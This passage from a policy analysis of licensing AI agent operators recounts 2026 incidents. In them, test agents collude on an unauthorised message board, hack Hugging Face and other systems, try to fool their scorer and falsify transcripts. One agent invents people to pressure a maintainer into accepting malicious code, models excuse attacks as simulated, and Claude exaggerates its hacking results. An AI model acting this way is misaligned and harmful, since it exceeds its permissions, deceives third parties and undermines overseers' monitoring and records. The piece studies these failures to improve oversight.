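Rules based on a developer's own assessments work only if someone can check those assessments. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that independent evaluators play a key part in assessing whether a model's risks are acceptable under the EU's Code of Practice. But the Code is voluntary, and a developer may show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

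The Commission can also use its new right of access to run its own tests on a model. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, advises the AI Office on how to evaluate models and can alert it to systemic risks. The panel discussed incidents of loss of control at a special meeting on 9 October 2026, according to the European Commission.

The European Union's July amendments give the AI Office powers similar to a bank examiner's over a company that built both an agent and its model. Its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, examine its records and question its staff. They can order the company to keep data and explain how the agent works, and they can bring in independent auditors. The AI Office can also penalize the company for each day it refuses an inspection. But it has no right to enter a laboratory in California, so there it would depend on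 the documents and access the company provides.

California's law gives outsiders much less. It requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to let any in. Someone who reads a company's published framework usually cannot tell whether the company did what it promised there.

A state legislature could require outside inspections of the few companies that train the most advanced models. New York's new office would be a natural place to start, because it belongs to a department that already examines banks. Its examiners could inspect how a developer tests its models and oversees its own agents. But they would not see the permissions the pump manufacturer had given an agent built on one of those models.

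## Three incidents and who noticed them

Logs and safety frameworks only help if somebody notices when an agent goes wrong. Three incidents give some evidence of who does. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Later that month, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In the third case, in September 2025, Anthropic found hackers using Claude to attack companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes the hackers worked for the Chinese state.

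| | Hugging Face, July 2026 | AISI test, July 2026 | Espionage campaign, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | OpenAI | Anthropic (OpenAI in one of the ten runs) | Anthropic |
| Operator | OpenAI | AISI | The hackers |
| Who could see the conduct | OpenAI saw the agents' reasoning and actions; Hugging Face saw what reached its servers | AISI had the full transcripts; outsiders saw public posts and messages | Anthropic saw the requests to its model; each target saw its own network |
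| Who noticed first | An OpenAI team saw early signs; Hugging Face caught the break-in itself | AISI's security team, though a software maintainer had the suspicious code in front of him | Anthropic, as far as is publicly known |
| Who could stop it | OpenAI; Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems | AISI | The hackers, or Anthropic by closing their accounts |

These three incidents are among the best documented, but they are not a representative sample, so they can show that a certain kind of failure happens but not how often. An operator that never noticed an incident, or kept quiet about it, would not appear in the table. All three cases involve hacking, and none involves an ordinary business agent like the pump manufacturer's. They are not the only cases, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta both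 admitted, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during tests.

### Hugging Face: the warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent received a piece of software and had to exploit a weakness in it to retrieve hidden data. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had trained the models, built the agents and set them to work, so it was developer, agent provider and operator at once. An internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and never intended to release it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, with reduced safeguards.

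The test had 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave each other messages on an internal software service, which became a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July. It found that they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

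OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
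| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the internal service; OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it, and rebuilds it |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes; the agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
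| 19 July | Another security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

OpenAI staff had evidence of trouble on three occasions before the break-in. A team saw the message board in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. On 27 June the responders knew which test was involved and that the agents were communicating and moving through the research network, but they let the run continue. On 5 July the company found a serious compromise and repaired it competently, but restarted the tests two days later.

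According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge of the response to the July outage did not know about the message board or appreciate what the agents' communication meant. They treated the outage as a security fault to fix. Someone who had also read the May observations might have asked what the same agents would try next.

The agents' written reasoning would have been a better warning than any of these alerts. OpenAI already used automatic monitors to read such reasoning during many of its training runs and for most of its internal coding agents, but it had not switched them on for these tests. The agents were often candid. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized", and others refused to take part because they recognised that the group was hacking.

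OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, by about 10 July. That is nine days before the alert that finally led it to investigate. The estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody acted on the one on 27 June.

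OpenAI now expects the people who receive its most serious alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This is better than a general instruction to monitor because it specifies in advance what to do when nobody is sure. A similar rule could have helped Knight Capital's engineers in 2012. An operator licence could include the same rule, with a time limit that depends on how much damage the agent could do.

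### Hugging Face: the victim and the outside investigators

Hugging Face had much less information than OpenAI because it could see only what reached its own systems, but it acted sooner on what it had. It counted about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). Enough succeeded for the agents to run their own code on 41 production servers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

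Three days later, in its public disclosure, the company described the intruder as an autonomous agent system (Cyber Daily, *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident*, 2026). OpenAI still did not know that the agents were its own. It learned this about a week after the breach (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

The two companies solved the case by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating.

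A register of agents would have helped little here, because the agents were using other people's credentials and had no reason to identify themselves. A traceback duty like the one for telephone carriers might have helped more. If every licensed operator had to answer urgent enquiries about its servers within 24 hours, Hugging Face could have asked OpenAI about that server name as soon as it recognised the name. It might have done so before 16 July, if it had found the name by then.

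Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems but could not shut them down. From 13 to 19 July, the agents turned to OpenAI's internal network and gained full administrator control of a research computing cluster. Axios reports that they could read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An operator whose agents can get into its monitoring system may not be able to rely on that system for long.

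OpenAI also took longer to stop the agents than one might expect, given that it owned everything involved. It began to halt the ExploitGym runs soon after the alert on 19 July. By 23 July it had reported that all work using that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. It is now building tools that can halt every run of a given type at once. A licence condition that an operator "can stop the agent" would mean little without a drill to measure how long it takes to stop every copy, including any that staff have forgotten.

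METR confirmed much of what the agents did, but did not confirm OpenAI's account of its own warnings. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose which dates the review covered and could remove confidential information from the published report. The review did not cover the events of May or OpenAI's response.

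Only the company has said that its leaders did not understand the message board on 5 July, and it would be blamed if they had. An inspector with a licensing authority's powers could have asked for the May messages and interviewed the on-call staff from 27 June. American prosecutors may still get some of this material. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents.

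METR's review is also relevant to how far an inspector could trust an agent's records. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify those transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained false entries, always on a small scale. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its own graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different kinds of records. In either case, an operator should keep its official log somewhere the agent cannot write to, since an inspector would otherwise be relying in part on the agent's honesty.

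### The UK AI Security Institute: three days, then one hour

AISI tests new models to see what a capable attacker could do with them. In July 2026 it was using "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent must find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking, which it is allowed to do as a trusted tester. AISI was the operator because it set the task, chose the tools and controlled the connection.

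AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 actions in ten of the runs that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project. Without being told to deceive anyone, it then invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code.

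The maintainer refused. A member of the public who also suspected the code opened it safely in an isolated environment. Neither could have known that a government laboratory was behind it. A sales clerk at one of the pump manufacturer's suppliers would be in a similar position if an agent invented three colleagues to vouch for an order. He could check the order and the names, but he would have to be suspicious first. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

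The agents acted outside the test from 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines. The staff running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code, and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

That hour compares well with OpenAI's response, although AISI had far fewer agents to stop. But the transcripts had been accumulating for up to three days, and AISI had no system designed to monitor the test while it ran. The security team caught the agent through its network traffic. An agent with less noticeable traffic might have continued until someone read its transcript.

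AISI also made mistakes that only an operator could make or prevent. In some runs it misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed the task could not be solved within the permitted limits. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. Better instructions might have prevented part of the harm, but the rest was a problem with the model, since in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

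The operator could, however, connect the actions of different developers' agents, which no developer could do. One Mythos 5 agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, the site that hosts the software project, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public, according to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control*. Anthropic had records only of what Claude did and OpenAI only of what GPT did, but AISI had run both. A business that buys agents from several vendors and lets them work on the same accounts could make the same connections.

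### What each side could establish afterwards

In August, AISI could not tell whether the agent had known it was dealing with real people. AISI and Anthropic each published a further investigation on 23 October.

To repeat the test safely, AISI recreated it as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often used invalid reasoning to justify treating its targets as part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

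This complicates OpenAI's chosen remedy, a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning. The monitor works well if the agent writes that it is attacking a third party without permission, but if the agent writes that the third party is simulated, the monitor has to recognise that the excuse is false. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. An operator can often check the facts directly, for example by looking up whether an account belongs to its own test.

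Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the worst transcript in detail and then the other eight in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test. As the developer, Anthropic could also check whether the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, behaved better. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

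The two organisations disagree about the reason for the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that it could come from better training, or that the newer models could be better at recognising a test. If they behave well because they suspect they are being watched, the figure in real use may be higher than 30%. More simulations may not settle this, because a model can suspect that those are tests too. Records of agents working for ordinary operators would be better evidence, and a licensing authority could collect them.

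So AISI could reconstruct and vary the circumstances but relied on Anthropic to retrain the model, and Anthropic needed AISI's transcripts to know what had gone wrong. The incident also made their cooperation harder. Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests and, as eWeek reports, kept its latest Claude model out of the UK's pre-release testing. A licence could set agreed standards for containing such tests, which might give a developer more confidence to resume them.

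### Licences that stop at commercial use

Both July incidents happened during tests, so a licence required only for selling an agent or using one in a commercial service would have covered neither. OpenAI's research model would not have needed one even later, because the company never planned to release it. The EU's research exemption creates a similar gap, as the Commission's planned investigations have shown. The Frontier Act, an American bill introduced after the incidents, would let the government suspend a model's "internal use" as well as its deployment.

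OpenAI's internal use also had fewer safeguards than its customers' use. The company normally runs its models with standing instructions, filters and a second model that reviews risky actions, but it left these off to measure the models' full abilities. After the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to compromise other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The reviewing model would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after the fact, but if the results are even roughly right, a licence limited to commercial use would cover the safer agents and leave out the more dangerous ones.

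An operator licence without a research exemption would avoid this gap, but it would also need to bind public bodies, because AISI is part of a government department. There is a fair argument for lighter rules on testing, because it is meant to find dangers before they reach the public, and taking months to approve each test would do harm. But conditions on containment need not cause much delay. A licence could require operators to justify internet access for each test, as AISI now expects of its staff, and to use monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, which AISI is introducing.

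A licensing scheme would also have to require somebody to read the records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests and connected them to the internet by mistake, while telling Claude it was in a simulation with no internet connection.

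The search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found these in August, while collecting material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan covered roughly 481 million transcripts and passed 9.2 million to Claude for a closer look. The search found no other case as serious as the four.

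Anthropic had therefore held the record of the January incident for about seven months without knowing what was in it. A duty to keep logs would have made no difference, because the log already existed. No human staff could read 481 million transcripts, and an AI reviewer can overlook things, as the first search did. The tests were supposed to have no internet connection, so an automatic alarm on any outside connection would have taken less work and could have caught all four incidents when they began. Operators of ordinary agents could set similar alarms for anything that should never happen, such as a purchasing agent creating a user account.

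### The espionage campaign: an operator who would not apply

The third incident, which Anthropic described in November 2025, differs from the other two because the operators were hackers who intended the harm. They built their own system around Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, to direct many tasks at once. They falsely presented the work to the model as legitimate security testing.

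The attackers targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

Anthropic noticed the suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. It spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, closing accounts as it identified them, and notifying affected organisations and the authorities. In this case the developer had the best view, because the requests for all thirty attacks passed through its servers, while each target could see only its own network. Ten days was still a long time, because the operation often sent several requests a second at its peak.

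Outside security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that companies usually share after an attack, such as the internet addresses the hackers used, so other defenders could not check the account or search their own networks for the same hackers. It gave little public evidence for linking the group to China. It also corrected its first announcement, which had put the attack's speed at thousands of requests per second. Some researchers thought the hackers could have done most of this with existing automated tools.

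The 80% to 90% figure is especially hard to interpret. An agent that scans a network can take thousands of small steps while a person makes one decision about whom to attack, and that decision would barely affect a count of steps. Anthropic also reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work. The hackers had to check its results, which must have used up some of the time they saved. For licensing, the main point is still that Anthropic found hostile customers by watching how they used its model.

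An operator licence would have done little to stop these hackers. Breaking into computers was already a crime, and people who do it for a foreign government will not apply for permission or worry about losing it. Requiring Anthropic to check every customer's licence before providing a coding agent might not have stopped them either, because they were already posing as a security firm to the model and could well have done the same to a licensing authority. Telephone carriers that the FCC removes can return under new names, and a state has more money and patience than most of those carriers. The check might still have helped, because false papers take time to prepare and leave a trail for investigators.

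Anthropic could close the accounts only because Claude is a hosted model. If the hackers had used an open-weight model, the thirty targets would have had to notice the attacks themselves. Developers' public reports would also omit such a campaign. Anthropic's catching this group is therefore very weak evidence of what share of hostile operators a developer would catch.

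## Who can observe and control an agent over a long deployment

An agent that orders pump parts for a month is more likely to go wrong in a way that sets off no alarm than through hacking, which security staff know to look for. The case for licensing its operator therefore depends on who would notice such a failure and who could do something about it.

### How long agents work alone

METR defines an AI model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The tasks are mostly software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

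The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model runs. A model may finish a 27-hour task much faster than a person would, and one that succeeds half the time may still be unfit to work alone for a day, let alone a month. The exact number is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the horizon's doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions. But a consistent error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than the step from 30 minutes to five hours.

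Everyday work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Models also perform worse when success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Success is similarly hard to check when a purchasing agent weighs price against delivery time.

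Records of real use show agents working alone for much shorter periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, and in late September 2025 that threshold was under 25 minutes. The data cover interactive coding sessions, not agents that businesses run in the background. A later Anthropic report found that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but that figure does not show how long they left it to work alone.

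People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of stretches of work, compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to stepping in when something looked wrong. A licence that required a person to approve every action would probably lead to many careless approvals.

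Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not check the underlying data by hand because of its privacy rules.

### What each company can see and do

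Suppose the vendor of the pump manufacturer's agent runs it on rented cloud servers. The agent either sends its requests to a hosted model or uses an open-weight model installed on the same servers. This choice mostly affects what the model's developer can observe and control.

| What someone must know | Developer, hosted model | Developer, open-weight model | Agent provider | Operator | Cloud host | Supplier |
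|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's tendencies | Yes, from tests and use | From tests before release | Partly, from its own tests | Little | No | No |
| The agent's instructions | While it keeps the requests | No | Yes | Those it wrote | No | No |
| Credentials and permissions | Only traces in the requests | No | Those it connected | Yes | No | Only for its own portal |
| The agent's actions | Many, but not always as one session | No | Yes | If the vendor shares the log | Only traffic and computing use | Only those that reach it |
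| Real-world effects | Rarely | No | Rarely | Yes, on its own business | No | Yes, on its own business |
| Patterns across customers | Yes | No | Among its own customers | No | Only unusual traffic | Among its own buyers |

| What someone must do | Developer, hosted model | Developer, open-weight model | Agent provider | Operator | Cloud host | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Yes | Only by releasing a new version | Mainly if it is open-weight | No | No | No |
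| Block an action | By refusing a request | No | Yes | Yes, through limits and approvals | Crudely, by cutting connections | By refusing the order |
| Limit permissions | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Only on its own portal |
| Revoke credentials | Only access to the model | No | Those it issued | Yes | Only for its servers | Only for its portal |
| Stop the agent | By cutting off the vendor | No | Yes | Yes | By switching off the server | No |
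| Repair the damage | No | No | In its own software | By cancelling orders and correcting records | From backups, if it has them | By accepting returns |

The developer of a hosted model has a limited view of the agents other companies build on it. Anthropic has no reliable way to connect separate requests from an outside company's agent into one session. When Claude orders a financial trade, Anthropic cannot tell whether the trade is real or simulated. It can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but only because it also provides the agent. Anthropic could stop an outside vendor's agent by closing the vendor's account, but that would stop the agents of all the vendor's customers.

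Only the operator has both the full list of credentials and a view of what arrives at the factory. It does not hold the log, which is stored on the vendor's servers. A manufacturer that hosts the agent itself also has the log, but loses the vendor's help in reading it.

### How long the records last

Under their standard terms in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic stored for up to 30 days the requests they received from companies that built on their models, along with the models' responses. There were exceptions for legal duties and suspected abuse. Anthropic could keep material it had flagged for breaking its usage policy for up to two years. Customers with sensitive data could ask for zero retention, under which the developer stored almost nothing once the model had answered. Automatic checks could still run on each request as it passed through, but nobody at the developer could later review a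 month of requests.

Courts can override these periods. From May to September 2025, an order in the *New York Times*'s copyright case required OpenAI to keep material it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not cover customers with zero retention.

The developer may have no record at all if the customer reaches its model through a cloud company. In 2025 Amazon told customers of Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, that the developers could not see customers' prompts. An investigator seeking records from the developer of a closed model on such a service would be in much the same position as with an open-weight model.

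The EU will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for six months, so thirty days is short by comparison. But making developers keep everything for longer would be a poor solution, because a month of the pump manufacturer's requests would reveal its prices, stock levels and suppliers, and a hospital's would reveal far more. It would be better for the operator to hold the full log for perhaps a year, under a contract requiring the vendor to hand it over. The developer would need to keep only a short record of which model version answered each request and when.

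### Thirty days with a purchasing agent

Suppose the manufacturer's agent starts work with its usual £20,000 budget and list of approved suppliers. It normally buys 400 seals at a time for £4 each.

On day 6 the seal supplier redesigns its page and starts selling in packs of ten. The agent enters 400 as before and orders 4,000 seals for £16,000, which is within the budget. The supplier knows that the page has changed but not how many seals the manufacturer needs. The developer, if it looked, would see the agent trying to buy 400 seals and entering 400. A limit of £2,500 per order would have stopped the purchase, but only the manufacturer knows its own buying well enough to set that limit. A clerk happens to read the confirmation and cancels the order in time.

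On day 12 the developer updates its hosted model without telling anyone. The old version waited when a part was out of stock, but the new one is more likely to accept a substitute. The agent buys nitrile seals of the right size instead of fluorocarbon ones, which withstand more heat. The order is within every limit on price and quantity. When a seal fails in a test a week later, the engineers blame the supplier.

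The vendor could have noticed that substitutions had risen among all its customers since day 12, and the developer knows what it changed that day, but neither knows that these pumps run hot. A list of permitted part numbers would have prevented the mistake, and a log that included the model version would have made it much easier to explain. A surprise like this is unlikely with an open-weight model, because the model changes only when the vendor installs a new one. But the developer could not correct a fault in the version already installed.

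Meanwhile, the manufacturer's staff have been giving the agent more permissions. On day 3 a manager gives it access to email to chase a late delivery. On day 14 another manager lets it add new suppliers because a regular one has run out of bearings. On day 22 the accounts clerk goes on holiday, and the agent is allowed to pay invoices of up to £5,000. Each decision is reasonable, but together they let the agent create a supplier and then pay it, which accountants try not to let any one employee do. An inspector examining the agent on day 1 would have found nothing wrong. The manufacturer could have made each new permission expire after a week and had one named person approve them all.

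On day 26 a fraudster posing as a bearing maker emails an attractive offer. The agent adds the fraudster as a supplier and pays £4,800 in advance. If the same email went to many firms, the vendor might notice five customers paying one unfamiliar account, and the developer of a hosted model might notice the same text arriving from several vendors. But only the manufacturer is likely to ring the real bearing maker, and only the manufacturer and its bank can try to recover the money. Neither happens until day 47, when the bearings are due and do not arrive.

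By then, a developer that deletes requests after 30 days has no records from before day 17. It has deleted its records of the changed page, the model update and the day the agent was first able to add suppliers. Unless the manufacturer or its vendor kept a log, nobody can reconstruct how the clerk's holiday led to the £4,800 loss.

### One failure in 10,000 runs

Some failures are too rare for an operator to learn about from experience. Suppose that in one run out of 10,000, the model invents a supplier's confirmation. If the runs are independent, the chance that an operator with 200 runs sees at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^200, or about 2%. An operator would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one, which would take more than twelve years at 200 runs a month.

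A clean record over 200 runs is therefore weak evidence of reliability. It rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1.5%, which is 150 times the true rate. A vendor with 1,000 customers that each run the agent 200 times has 200,000 runs and should expect 20 failures. A developer with 2 million runs should expect about 200.

The developer finds the failures only if it keeps the records and a person or program examines them. If half the runs fall under zero retention, about 100 of the 200 failures leave no records to examine. A random check of 1% of the full 2 million runs would find about two of the failures. Suppose instead that an automatic reviewer reads every run, catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags one good run in a thousand. It would raise about 2,180 alerts, of which 180 would be real. Staff who spent ten minutes on each alert would need about 360 hours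 to review them all.

Even a perfect reviewer would miss failures that depend on facts outside the record. An order for nitrile seals, for example, looks normal to anyone who does not know the pump. Failures also tend to cluster. If the layout of one supplier's page causes the invented confirmations, an operator that buys from that supplier could see one every week while most others never see any. Finding rare faults in a model is mostly a job for developers and large vendors, but an operator's complaint may be their quickest way to learn where to look.

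### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The "least-cost avoider" principle in tort law holds that liability should fall on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply and effectively. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) apply it to AI in *Mapping AI Policy*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, but admit that people will disagree about who the least-cost avoider is. For example, if a system gives a patient false medical information, the developer could have trained it to be more cautious, the company that built the product could have added warnings, and the patient could have checked the information.

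The order for 4,000 seals shows that the answer depends on whether one counts the work of one customer or of all of them. The manufacturer could set up a limit on each order in about two hours, which is far less work than retraining a model. But if all 1,000 of the vendor's customers did the same, they would spend 2,000 hours, and the vendor could perhaps build the feature for all of them in 100. The vendor cannot choose the right limit for each customer, though, so the arrangement that takes the least work is for the vendor to supply the limit, switched on by default, and for each operator to set the number.

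The principle is easier to apply to three other problems. The manufacturer, as the operator, grants the agent's permissions, so it can very easily prevent them from accumulating. The developer should be responsible for a model's tendency to invent confirmations, because operators cannot retrain the model and most will never see the fault. The developer should also give notice of model updates, since it can do so in one message, while customers without notice might spend weeks working out what had changed. An operator licence could cover the permissions but would not bind the developer to address invented confirmations or announce updates.

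Curl and Rozenshtein also argue that rules aimed at an early stage, such as chips or cloud computing, are blunt and suit harms that are wrong in any setting, such as producing child sexual abuse material. They argue that rules for later stages, in which they include model developers, work better when harm depends on context, because the companies and people who use AI know more about how they use it. That is truer of an operator than of a developer. The harm from the £4,800 payment on day 26 depends on context, because paying a new supplier is ordinary business if the supplier exists and a loss if it doesn't, and the model's output is the same in both cases.

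That favours duties on operators for most business agents, but Curl and Rozenshtein warn that such rules can shift the work to people who lack the resources or incentive to do it. A manufacturer with 40 employees knows the context but has no one to study an agent's logs, so automatic limits would suit it better than a duty to monitor.

### Responsibility for acts the operator did not control

Regulators already tend to hold organisations responsible for what their automated systems do. A Dutch tax authority's scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, and the Dutch data protection regulator rejected the authority's argument that no human had decided to discriminate. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show that an AI system's autonomy gives little protection to the organisation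 that uses it.

They think this approach will work badly for agents. The organisation that uses an agent may never learn of weaknesses the developer has found, yet it is liable for "risks they cannot understand or control". Microsoft helped to fund the research, but the paper recommends extending regulation to AI suppliers, so it does not appear to favour Microsoft.

The objection is strongest for the model update. The manufacturer did not know about it, could not have prevented it and had no way to test the new version first. Punishing the firm for the first batch of wrong seals would achieve little. Punishment would be fair if the agent was still buying them two months later, or if the firm had no list of permitted parts. An operator licence can make this distinction by attaching penalties to things the operator controls, such as spending limits, permissions, records and how quickly it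 stops a faulty agent. Compensation is a separate matter, because a supplier left with thousands of unwanted seals should not have to wait while three companies argue over whose software was at fault.

Reed and colleagues also want the operator to remain primarily responsible, and expect it to restrict the agent by technical means instead of just reviewing its decisions afterwards. Their proposed interim test is whether the agent performed at least as well as a person would have in the same situation. A competent buyer would probably have asked an engineer before accepting nitrile, so the agent would fail that test.

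Supporters of operator licensing say operators could use contracts to get information from suppliers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms that outsource important work to make sure the supplier discloses any development that could materially affect the service, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data and premises. These rules led technology companies to write special terms for financial customers. A pump manufacturer could not negotiate such terms alone, but if thousands of licensed operators needed the same clause about model updates, vendors would have a good commercial reason to offer it and to demand the same from developers.

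A badly designed licence could make operators less careful. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that monitors thoroughly creates evidence against itself, while one that barely looks can plausibly claim ignorance. The manufacturer might decide it is safer not to know how often its agent accepts substitutes. A regulator could counter this by treating missing logs as a violation in themselves and by being lenient with operators that report a fault quickly. It would also have to inspect often enough for operators to expect a visit because, as Curl and Rozenshtein note, the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity.

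### Deployment cards

Developers already publish reports on new models, but these rely mainly on tests done before release. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose "model deployment cards", regular reports on what happens after release. The idea came from an August 2026 workshop with 25 people from AI companies, universities, regulators and standards bodies.

A card would have two parts. The first, on customers' use, could cover misuse, attempts to get around safeguards, how often agents cheat, and how reliable and honest the model is. The second, on the developer's internal use, could cover agents' attempts to escape, signs of collusion between them, how long models can run alone, and how many employees can access the model's parameters. Companies might publish a card each quarter, with some details only for auditors or regulators. Hadfield and colleagues say developers already have most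 of this data, and hope that one company's example would push the others to publish cards before any law requires it.

The manufacturer could use such a card to learn that a model invents confirmations in one run out of 10,000, which it would be unlikely to discover from its own 200 runs. The card would have to give the number of runs examined as well as the number of failures. Otherwise, a developer that examined few runs would look safer than one that examined many, even though 200 failures in 20,000 runs is a rate 100 times higher than 200 in 2 million. Developers that cannot group requests into sessions would need agent providers to count the runs.

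The cards would contain little information about open-weight models, whose developers never see most of the use. They would also miss harm that appears only at the operator's end, such as the wrong seals, unless operators reported it. A licensing authority could collect those reports and pass them to the developer with the firms' names removed. Quarterly reports would also be too slow for some purposes, such as announcing model updates. If the developer changed its model on day 12 of the quarter, the manufacturer might not read about it until the fourth month, so the developer would have to send notice separately, preferably before the change.

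## How each approach works across borders

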